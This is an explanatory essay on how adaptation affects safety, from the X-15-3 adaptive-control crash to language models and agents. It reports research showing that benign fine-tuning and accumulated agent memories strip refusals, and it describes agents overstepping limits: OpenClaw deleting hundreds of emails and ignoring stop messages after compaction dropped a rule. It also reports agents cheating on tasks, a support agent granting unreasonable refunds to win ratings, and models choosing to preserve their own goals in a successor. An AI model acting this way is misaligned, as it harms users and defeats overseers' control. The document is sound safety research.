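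The important setting was the gain, which set how far the tail surfaces moved to counter a given rate of rotation. The pilot selected it in two of the three aircraft. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96, that adjusted the gain automatically in pitch, roll and yaw. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a set size. This let it find a suitable gain without measuring airspeed or air density.

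The X-15-3 made 65 flights with this system, starting in December 1961. According to NASA, the aircraft responded to the pilot almost identically in nearly all aerodynamic conditions, and handling improved most during reentry. The designers did not need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics precisely. The system also coped with changes to the aircraft's shape. Its duplicate parts helped it cope with electronic failures, which pilots generally did not notice.

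NASA also found two weaknesses. Pilot commands and stray signals could lower the gain at a bad moment. At other times the gain went above the critical level, and the aircraft's motions grew instead of dying out.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael J. Adams took off on his seventh X-15 flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the timeline:

- 10:30:07: The X-15-3 drops from the B-52.
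- 10:31:07: The motor of an experiment on the wingtip begins to arc and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes.
- 10:31:28: Adams reports that two malfunction lights are on. He continues with the planned experiments, while the aircraft slowly turns off its heading.
- 10:33:25: Ground control tells him that he is a little high but in good shape.
- 10:34:01: Adams reports that he is in a spin.
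- 10:34:30: The aircraft comes out of the spin and enters a steep dive upside down.
- 10:34:37: The adaptive system begins to swing the control surfaces back and forth, as far and as fast as they can go.
- 10:34:54: The aircraft begins to break up.

Adams died in the accident. According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, after the spin he still had a good chance of rolling upright, pulling out of the dive and setting up a landing. But the oscillation prevented the control system from reducing the gain as the air pressure rose. The X-15 was descending at 160,000 feet per minute, fast enough for the air density to roughly double every six seconds, so a gain that suited the thin air was soon far too high.

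The accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft drift because of distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. It also concluded that the electrical disturbance had weakened the controls and added to his workload, and that the adaptive system had then caused the break-up. Its two main recommendations, a heading display in the control room and medical tests of pilots' sensitivity to vertigo, did not concern the adaptive system.

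Later investigators put less of the blame on the pilot, Adams. Barshi and colleagues name two main causes: nobody had required environmental tests of the experiment that arced, and neither the aircraft nor ground control had warned Adams that his controls and data might be unreliable. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise find that failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments substantially affected his decisions.

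Barshi and colleagues list the adaptive system's design as a contributing factor. Engineers already knew that the system tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, and the design allowed a fault in the system to interfere with the pilot's control. Adams would probably have prevented the final oscillation if he had switched the system off when he changed to manual control, but the evidence suggests he forgot. Barshi and colleagues also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble.

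The adaptation destroyed the aircraft after the pilot had survived the spin, although it had not started the emergency. The system adapted too slowly when conditions changed, which is a failure of safety during adaptation rather than a case of forgetting.

Engineers kept working on the approach. *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, a NASA article, reports that the adaptive control planned for the large Space Launch System rocket borrows ideas from the X-15. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* describes an adaptive controller that also uses gains prepared for different flight conditions and accounts for control surfaces that have reached the end of their travel.

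### What accident records can show

Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. A single accident is little evidence of whether adaptation makes flying more or less dangerous. The three X-15s made 199 flights, 65 of them with the MH-96 adaptive system. If the accident had been equally likely on every flight, there would have been a 33% chance of it happening to the adaptive aircraft. The case against the MH-96 rests on flight data and simulations rather than the accident count.

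The 64 earlier flights did not show that the system was safe either. Even with no fatal accidents, they would support an upper limit of only about 4.6% on the risk of a fatal accident per flight. They did reveal the tendency to oscillate, which would not have appeared in a record of deaths alone.

Robot accidents raise the same problem. An investigator can sort them by whether the robot had learned on site, had received an update from its maker or was still running its original software, but this history doesn't establish the cause. A robot that has been learning all week may drop a parcel because a cable snaps. To find out whether learning caused the accident, the investigator needs the version that was running at the time, the released version and a recording of what the sensors detected. If the released version would have made the same mistake, learning was probably not the cause. A system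 that adapts from second to second, as the MH-96 did, may leave no copy of the version that failed unless it keeps a log.

A lack of accidents among learning robots would be weak evidence of safety if few of them are in use or an operator always stands next to them. To support a claim of at most one serious accident per million hours, a fleet would need to run for about three million hours without one. That would take 96 robots more than three and a half years, working day and night. By then, each robot would have changed its policy many times, and hours worked under an old policy may be weak evidence of the risk under the current one.

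## Refusals and caution after further training of a language model

Language models can also keep learning after release. A hospital may fine-tune a chat model on its own medical questions, much as Cursor retrains Composer. The model's refusals of harmful requests depend on the same weights as its other skills, as the robot arm's care with the mug did, so an update that improves its medical answers can also weaken its refusals.

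### How training produces a refusal

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a language model to continue text of every kind, including instructions for committing crimes. Developers then train it to refuse some requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 examples to train refusals. Half were harmful requests, each with a detailed refusal, and half were harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, which helps to keep a model from refusing too much.

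Training on such examples lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where x is the request, y_t is token number t of the desired answer, and p is the probability that the model gives this token after the ones before it. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.3 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds only 0.1.

Fine-tuning on medical questions minimises the same loss on new requests and answers. None of the new requests is harmful, so the loss does not rise if the model stops refusing harmful ones.

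According to *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that ten deliberately designed examples could undo a model's safety training, and that ordinary datasets could weaken it by accident. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that even 100 harmless examples could do this. They retrained all the weights of the chat model Llama 3.1 8B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, and the attack success rate rose from 6% to 75%. In a version that had first been trained on about 10,000 more refusals, the attack success rate still rose from 0% to 60%.

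Many developers instead fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes each grid of weights W and trains a small correction, BA, that is added to it. B and A are narrow matrices whose width is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid and a rank of 32, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. With LoRA, training on the same 100 examples left Llama's attack success rate at 2%, but training on 5,000 examples raised it to 45%.

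### Which harmless data do damage

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets and three random seeds. In 84 of the versions, the share of harmful requests that the model carried out rose by at least 10 percentage points.

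Training on general instructions weakened refusals the most. With Alpaca, refusals fell in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, by a median of 22 points. Training on school maths problems or medical exam questions mostly changed refusal rates by only a few points. The exception was OLMo 2 13B, which carried out harmful requests 23 to 35 points more often after training on maths.

Maths training did more damage in other experiments. Alssum and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on maths problems from the same collection, and the success rate of attacks on the model reached 66%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after maths training even in Llama 3.1 8B, which kept its refusals in the runs by Cao, Lyu and colleagues. The amount of training may explain part of the difference. Cao, Lyu and colleagues used 1,600 examples once each, whereas Alssum and colleagues used 5,000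 examples three times each. The model Alssum and colleagues used had also learned to refuse from only 10,000 examples.

Changing only the random seed also moved the final rate, by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. If two offices retrain the same model on the same data, one copy may keep its refusals while the other loses them, so each copy needs its own test.

### Forgetting, first words and conflicting gradients

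Alssum and colleagues attribute the loss to catastrophic forgetting. This describes the outcome well but leaves open what the model has lost. It may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer both.

Another explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) cite evidence for this in *SafeAnchor*. Each later token depends on those first few. Suppose a model refuses 98% of the time after an apologetic opening and 2% of the time after a direct one. If it opens with an apology in 95% of cases, it refuses about 93% of harmful requests. If fine-tuning on direct answers lowers the share of apologetic openings to 30%, it refuses only about 31%, even though it continues after each opening just as it did before.

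Guo, Chen and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned Llama models could still refuse by making them start their answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". The attack success rate fell from 60% to 2% in the model trained on about 10,000 extra refusals, and from 86% to 35% in one trained on 256. Adding the phrase did not change the weights, so these models could still refuse once they had started to.

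The third explanation concerns gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If g_user is the gradient for the user's data, g_safe is the gradient for the refusal examples, and η is the step size, one small training step changes the loss on the refusal examples by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta \; g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

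When the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the refusal loss rises. On this account, a developer could protect refusals by leaving out the training examples that conflict with them.

Guo, Chen and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by conflict and trained on the 100 with the least. In the model with 256 extra refusals, the attack success rate reached 54%, compared with 83% for 100 random examples. A second ranking method gave 62%, but in the model with 10,000 extra refusals, its low-conflict examples did slightly more damage than random ones. Conflict can therefore worsen the loss of refusals, but refusals can also collapse without much conflict. The formula also describes only one small step, and a long run can reach weights where the gradients are quite different.

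### What the model still registers

Cao, Lyu and colleagues investigated what fine-tuning removes by using probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal signals as input. They trained the probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that carried out 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, however, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. The signals for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones, and they had moved furthest for the requests that the model went on to carry out.

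This is good evidence against one kind of forgetting, since the models still register that a request is harmful but act on it less. However, a probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. On requests from collections the probes had not seen, the separation at the end of the request also fell somewhat, to a median of 84% of the original where refusals had weakened.

After training a model on 100 harmless examples, Guo, Chen and colleagues brought its attack success rate back to 0% with ten safety examples. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, they did so with 50. Ten examples could hardly have taught a model to recognize harmful requests from scratch, so this result also suggests that the ability had survived the harmless training.

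### Replay, restraint and merging

If refusals fade because the new training data contain none, a developer can add some to the data. Alssum and colleagues tested this and several alternatives on Llama 2 7B. They first trained the model to refuse, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on maths, classifying film reviews or writing code.

- Three methods keep a few hundred safety examples. DER replays them and tries to reproduce the original model's output scores. Refresh Learning replays them after a brief unlearning step. A-GEM uses them to find g_safe, and removes the part of each update that would raise the refusal loss.
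- Two methods restrain the network without keeping safety examples for the later training. EWC penalises changes to important weights, as in the robot experiments. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the network's last internal signals on the user's data close to those of the original model.
- MagMax merges models afterwards. For each weight, it compares the changes recorded after safety training and after the new task, and keeps the larger.

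DER minimises

$$L_{\text{user}} + \lambda \; \underset{(x,z)}{\text{average}} \; \lVert f(x) - z \rVert^2$$

where x is a stored request, f(x) is the current model's scores for the possible tokens, and z is the original model's scores. This protects the model's responses to harmful requests directly, whereas EWC protects weights and can only hope that the responses follow.

The table shows attack success rates in per cent after training on entirely harmless data.

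| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |

Replay only slightly reduced performance on the new tasks. With DER, the model solved 22.0% of maths problems, compared with 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. EWC reduced the model's success rate on coding problems from 20.7% to 8.5%.

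DER also reduced the attack success rate after maths training from 84% to 7% in Mistral 7B and from 79% to 4% in Gemma 2B. The training data in that comparison probably included 10% harmful examples, the default in *Unforgotten Safety*.

With 10% harmful examples in the maths data, the Llama model trained with DER refused 14% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 3% for LwF. LwF therefore seems the better compromise at that level. At 20%, however, LwF's attack success rate rose to 56%, while DER's stayed below 4%.

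### Losses that add up

A model that adapts on site may go through many rounds of training. Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama 2 7B Chat on medicine, then law, then code, with 5,000 examples each. They measured safety as the average of three percentages, for refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully and avoiding social bias. The score fell from 91.4 before this training to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law and 43.6 after code. After further training on finance and science, it was 24.9. The order of the first three subjects made little difference.

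Their remedy, SafeAnchor, works in four steps.

1. It uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in the LoRA weights that most affect safe behaviour.
2. During training on a new subject, it removes most of each update's movement in those directions.
3. It also penalises changes in the model's outputs on the safety examples.
4. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5% of its original value, the model trains briefly on safety examples again.

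With SafeAnchor, the safety score was still 85.2 after three subjects and 81.6 after five. Performance on the first three subjects averaged 61.4, compared with 62.7 for ordinary LoRA. Most of the benefit came from restricting the updates, which alone kept the safety score at 82.4. SafeAnchor slowed the decline, but the score still fell by about two points per subject.

The composite score makes it hard to tell how much of the loss concerns refusals. The score averages three percentages, so a fall of 47.8 points means that they fell by 143 points in total. Refusals can account for at most 100 of these, so the truthfulness and bias scores must have fallen by at least 43 points combined. This may partly explain why mixing 10% safety examples into each subject's data kept the score at only 64.8, even though replay worked so well for Alssum and colleagues, whose experiments covered one new task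 at a time and counted only harmful answers.

### Leaving out the examples that pull hardest

Safety examples are not always available. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that filters the new data instead. It calculates the length of each example's gradient, which shows how strongly the example would change the weights. The longest gradients tend to come from examples that require a short answer where the chat model would write a long one. Training on the examples with the longest gradients moved the models back towards their behaviour before safety training. The method therefore keeps the 20% of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median length.

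Three models were each trained in four successive stages, on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the four stages and three runs.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random fifth of the data | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Penalty on KL divergence from the original | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
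| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA (a separate set of directions per task) | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Fifth with median gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Part of the gain comes from training on less data. On Llama, training on a random fifth of the data achieved nearly half of the reduction. Choosing examples by gradient achieved the rest but required 51% more computation. Average performance on the new tasks was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning on Llama, and higher on the two Qwen models. EWC again helped unevenly, and on a broader set of attacks on Llama it did slightly worse than no protection (31% compared with 28%, where lower is better).

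### Harmful data and the limits of repair

Data from live use may also contain harmful material. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a model that reads images and text, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it about unrelated subjects. A second model scored the worst of three answers from 0 (harmless) to 100.

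The average score rose from about 1 to 71 on questions about ordinary images and reached 41 on text-only questions. With a LoRA rank of 8 instead of 128, the scores were 39 for images and only 1 for text, so a developer who tested the rank-8 model with text alone would have missed the damage.

Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from another subject lowered the image score from 71 to 41. Adjusting the network's internal signals while it ran lowered the score to 50 at best. Both repairs were much less complete than the recovery Guo, Chen and colleagues achieved with ten examples, but the results are not directly comparable because Gulati and Raval had taught the model new harmful behaviour, which their repair data did not directly address. Most of their results also come from a single small model.

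### Are other dispositions as fragile?

Further training affects a model's honesty about what it doesn't know much as it affects refusal. According to *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025), models that had learned to admit when they could not answer a question often made up answers after fine-tuning on a subject. Their internal signals still differed between questions they could answer and ones they could not, and about 60 training steps restored much of their honesty.

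Deception may depend more on bad data. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), mixing 1% of misaligned examples into ordinary training data lowered the honesty of Qwen2.5 7B by 25%, and by more than 30% relative to a control model fine-tuned without those examples. The control must therefore have been somewhat more honest than the original. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 8%. Truthfulness varied little in the experiments by Bach and colleagues. On Qwen2.5, the six methods in the table scored between 38% and 43% for truthfulness, while their attack success rates ranged from 10% to 37%.

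Further training can remove a model's refusal to share dangerous knowledge much more easily than it can teach the model knowledge it lacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on hazardous biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents without reducing general abilities. The filtered models substantially resisted attempts to teach them the subject, over as many as 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. By contrast, several hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining.

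The difference arises because a model trained to refuse still has the relevant knowledge, so a small change can make it answer. A filtered model would first have to learn the subject, and it is unlikely to learn it from medical records or customer emails. But filtering limits only the knowledge stored in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in their context, for example from a search tool.

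Developers can also instil values during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations, amounting to about 1% of the training text. They then gave the model choices such as whether to build a successor that follows its developers' goals or one that preserves the model's own goals. The model chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the extra documents. After both models had the same safety training and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 9% and 34%.

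The advantage survived a long round of further training, but two other results in the study complicate the idea that the effects of early training last. Most of the benefit remained when the documents appeared only in the last tenth of pretraining. A model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI made more misaligned choices at first, but after safety training it made fewer than the ordinary model. The questions also offered only two written options, so they measure stated choices rather than behavior.

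*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases fine-tuned behaviour, while behaviour from pretraining is far more robust. *Helpfulness Hurts* reports a counterexample, in which compassion that a model had learned late in pretraining declined during later training, by an amount that depended on the subject. The evidence that early values survive further training is therefore weaker than the evidence that missing knowledge stays missing, since harmless data cannot easily supply it.

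### Do larger models hold up better?

When LoRA training by Cao, Lyu and colleagues weakened refusals in Qwen3 models, the damage was smaller in the largest model. After these runs, Qwen3 8B carried out 23% to 34% of harmful requests, Qwen3 14B 13% to 36%, and Qwen3 32B 13% to 22%. However, refusals weakened as often in the 32B model as in the 8B model, in nine of 15 runs each. The damage may also have been smaller simply because the same training recipe changes a larger model less.

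Size matters less when comparing models from different families. In the experiments by Bach and colleagues, Qwen3 4B kept its refusals better than two models with about twice as many weights. Results from temporary updates give some evidence that larger models keep their refusals better. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that adapting to the user's prompt alone weakened refusals in several smaller models but hardly affected them in the two largest.

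Ji and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about lasting updates. Guo, Wu and Yiu report their finding that larger models tend more strongly to revert to pretraining behaviour. Scale seems to help when knowledge is removed before training. *DETER* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering out individual tokens became more effective as models grew.

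## Agents with fixed weights that keep memories and tools

An owner can avoid the losses that further training causes by freezing the weights and letting the agent learn through notes, tools and workflows. Apart from random variation, the model then responds to any given text as it did at release. But the agent keeps changing the text the model receives, and its refusals can still weaken.

### How an agent learns without training

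*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent learns. After each task, the agent summarizes the record of its actions and the feedback, which may be its own assessment, in a short note and adds the note to its memory M. When a new task x arrives, software looks up the most relevant notes, M(x), and gives them to the model with the task.

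The answer is then

$$y = \pi_\theta([x; M(x)])$$

where π_θ is the model with weights θ. As M grows, the same request can get a different answer.

In one of the paper's examples, a simulated household robot has three notes. The first two are advice to focus on the objects the task requires and to find an object before trying to use it. The third is that unnecessary steps do no harm if the main ones succeed. An inspector would probably approve all three. The robot then received the notes with a request to pour water from a mug onto an alarm clock and turn the clock on.

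### Harmless notes and harmful requests

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models whose notes came only from harmless tasks. For the web tests, the notes came from 812 tasks on simulated shops, forums and similar sites. The models then received BrowserART's 100 harmful browser tasks and 657 web cases from Agent-SafetyBench. For the household tests, the notes came from 269 chores, and the models then received 269 hazardous instructions from SafeAgentBench. At each step, the software retrieved three notes.

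The table shows attack success rates in per cent, without and with the notes.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
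| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 rates rose. Claude's six-task increase on BrowserART could be chance by itself, but chance is a poor explanation for all 21 increases, even though the comparisons share tests.

In these runs, the memory stayed fixed during testing. Zhao and colleagues also used ReasoningBank, a method that lets the agent keep adding notes as it works. With this method, attack success rates rose early and stayed high. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55% and never returned to its starting level.

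In the household tests, agents that retrieved seven or nine notes at a time were consistently less safe than those that retrieved one or three, even though every note was harmless.

A long prompt can disrupt a model's behavior regardless of its content, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control in which they removed the notes and lengthened the agent's standing instructions by the same amount. Across the five models in this control, the average attack success rate on BrowserART was 41% at the start, 53% with notes and 43% with longer instructions. In the household tests, the averages were 23%, 30% and 23%. Length can therefore hardly explain most of the increase, although the added instructions included clarifications and constraints that might have made the models a little more careful and hidden a small effect of length.

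### Why the notes have this effect

Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss to a memory full of notes from successful tasks, which describe how to proceed but not when to decline. They hired three annotators to examine the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, the annotators traced half of these cases to general procedures, such as opening something and then placing an object in it. Another 45% involved actions that are harmless in most settings but dangerous in the one at hand, such as lighting a flame.

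In the remaining 5%, the notes had mainly helped the agent format its answer correctly. This cause was much more common in the household tests, where it accounted for 18% to 39% of cases, depending on the model. Without the notes, those agents had failed to produce a usable plan, and the benchmark had counted the failure as safe. Some of the measured loss of safety is therefore a gain in competence, and the original scores overstated how careful the agents were.

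An agent in real use will also receive harmful requests and can store notes about them. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the harmless ones. When the agent stored only the harmful tasks it had completed, it became even less safe. When it stored refusals, alone or mixed with completed harmful tasks, most of the rise in unsafe behavior disappeared. However, the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had begun to refuse those as well. Notes about refusals, like notes about successes, can be too general.

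### Self-training, memory, tools and workflow

Shao and colleagues tested whether an agent becomes less safe when it changes any of its four parts.

Self-training is the only one of these changes that alters the weights. In the Absolute Zero method, a model sets itself programming problems and learns from solving them. All the models trained this way gradually became less safe over 200 training steps, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. A later round of safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%. After self-training, a computer-operating agent stopped refusing harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites that it had previously avoided.

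A programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing bugs in ordinary software and summarised its strategies. When Shao and colleagues gave it those summaries as memories, along with requests to write harmful programs, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

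An agent's notes can also record the wrong lesson about what pleases people. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. It behaved well until about round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings. With only ten test requests, each changed answer moves the result by ten percentage points, so the curve is weak evidence of how sudden such changes are. The logs are better evidence because they show that the highly rated refund came before the collapse.

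Shao and colleagues tested agents' use of tools with 25 cases of two tasks each. In one case, the agent writes a program to unpack an archive and later reuses it on an archive designed to place files outside the chosen folder. A program that doesn't check for this is adequate for the first task but dangerous for the second. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the cases ended unsafely. In some, the tool was faulty; in others, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where the remaining ages and postcodes could still identify patients.

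The workflow result is the most surprising because the new workflow looks harmless. AFlow searched for a better way to solve programming exercises and selected a workflow that makes three attempts and combines them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step could favour the more detailed answer, which was sometimes the more harmful one. If each attempt refused independently 36.3% of the time, and the combining step chose any answer over a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 4.8% of the time. This is close to the observed 5.6%, but the match may be partly luck because attempts by one model are unlikely to be independent.

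Some of these tests are quite artificial. For another memory test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases by hand in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a bad shortcut had earned good feedback. In one, a medical agent whose soothing replies had been popular suggests deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. Leading models took the shortcut in more than 60% of the cases, and never did so without the memories. This shows that a misleading history can sway a model, but not how often an agent in real use would build one up.

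### Results on newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. With the misleading histories, GPT-5.2 behaved unsafely in all ten sales cases and all ten customer service cases, compared with four sales cases and no customer service cases without them. Gemini 3 Pro, given the same histories, behaved unsafely in nine sales cases and all ten customer service cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved safely in all 40 cases.

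Claude did not show the same resistance in the tool tests, where it ended 40% of cases unsafely, compared with 24% for GPT-5.2 and 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. A reminder about security cut Gemini's unsafe rate to 16% but did not change Claude's. Reminders also had uneven effects in the memory tests, where one reduced GPT-5.2's unsafe sales cases from ten to none but did not help in customer service. A developer therefore cannot use results from one kind of test, or from one model, to predict how an agent will respond to another kind of change.

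The repeat also casts some doubt on the cases. Without memories, ten of the 11 models still behaved unsafely in 40% to 80% of the sales cases, whereas Shao and colleagues had found no unsafe behaviour. The two studies used different models and judged behaviour differently, and what counts as pushy selling is partly a matter of opinion.

*SEABench* (2026) compares agents that rewrite their own instruction files, memory procedures or tools with matching agents that do not. With three recent models, the self-modifying agents usually completed more tasks but failed safety tests that the unchanged agents passed. A stress test had searched for such cases, so the results show that these failures occur, but not how common they are. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a related danger, in which an agent completes a task by unsafe means and saves the method as a reusable skill.

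### Rules that vanish in a summary

Some rules exist only as a sentence in the context window. When the window fills up during a long session, the agent's software replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits a rule, the model no longer has it.

This appears to have happened to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, a free agent program that can operate a user's computer and email. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. In an explanation quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, she says this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction". The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026),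 an entry in a public record of AI incidents.

Yue's account explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued. She sent it four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, three of them telling it to stop, but it kept going until she intervened at the computer. Those messages were new, so the agent is unlikely to have missed them because of compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, restaged the incident 100 times with another model. No agent deleted an email without permission before compaction, but 30 did afterwards. The summary dropped the rule in 75 sessions, and 28 of these (37%) ended in unauthorised deletions, compared with two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule. Repeating the rule straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with such deletions from 30 to 13. In one session that the paper describes, the summary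 had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which may be why repeating the rule did not always help.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found a similar pattern with seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. No model broke a rule while it was in view. After the context was compacted into a summary once, the models broke the rule in 30% of cases. The rate depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

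The kind of rule mattered even more. Violations of company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or a $100 spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points, compared with only 6 for general norms, such as not revealing someone's social security number. Models learn to respect general norms in training, so the summary does not need to include them as it does a company's own rules, although further training could weaken those norms.

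Chen deliberately used very short summaries, which are more likely to omit the rule. When the length limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

Summaries lose fewer instructions under more realistic conditions, but they still lose some kinds more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real programming sessions containing 269 user instructions. The next summary kept 81% of the instructions. It lost 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues had found that summaries kept 17% of rules on average, but they had mostly inserted the rules into long, unrelated conversations and used smaller models to summarise them.

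Losses also accumulate, because each summary draws on the one before. Salle and colleagues gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of about half a rule per summary, GPT-5.4 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7, even though the software's instructions explicitly required them to preserve constraints. The agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so the lost rules did not cause the cheating in these runs. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, more frequent summaries made no measurable difference to task scores, so a developer who checked only those scores would not notice the missing rules.

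The simplest remedy is to keep rules out of the text that gets summarised. In Chen's tests, rules in the system message, which the software does not compact, survived intact. Reinserting a rule after each compaction also brought violations back to zero, using about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues used a small model to pick out rules from the user's messages and keep them in a separate list, which preserved more than 90% of them. OpenClaw has a file for lasting notes. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that the agent edited this file after the incident and that the file's contents effectively survive compaction.

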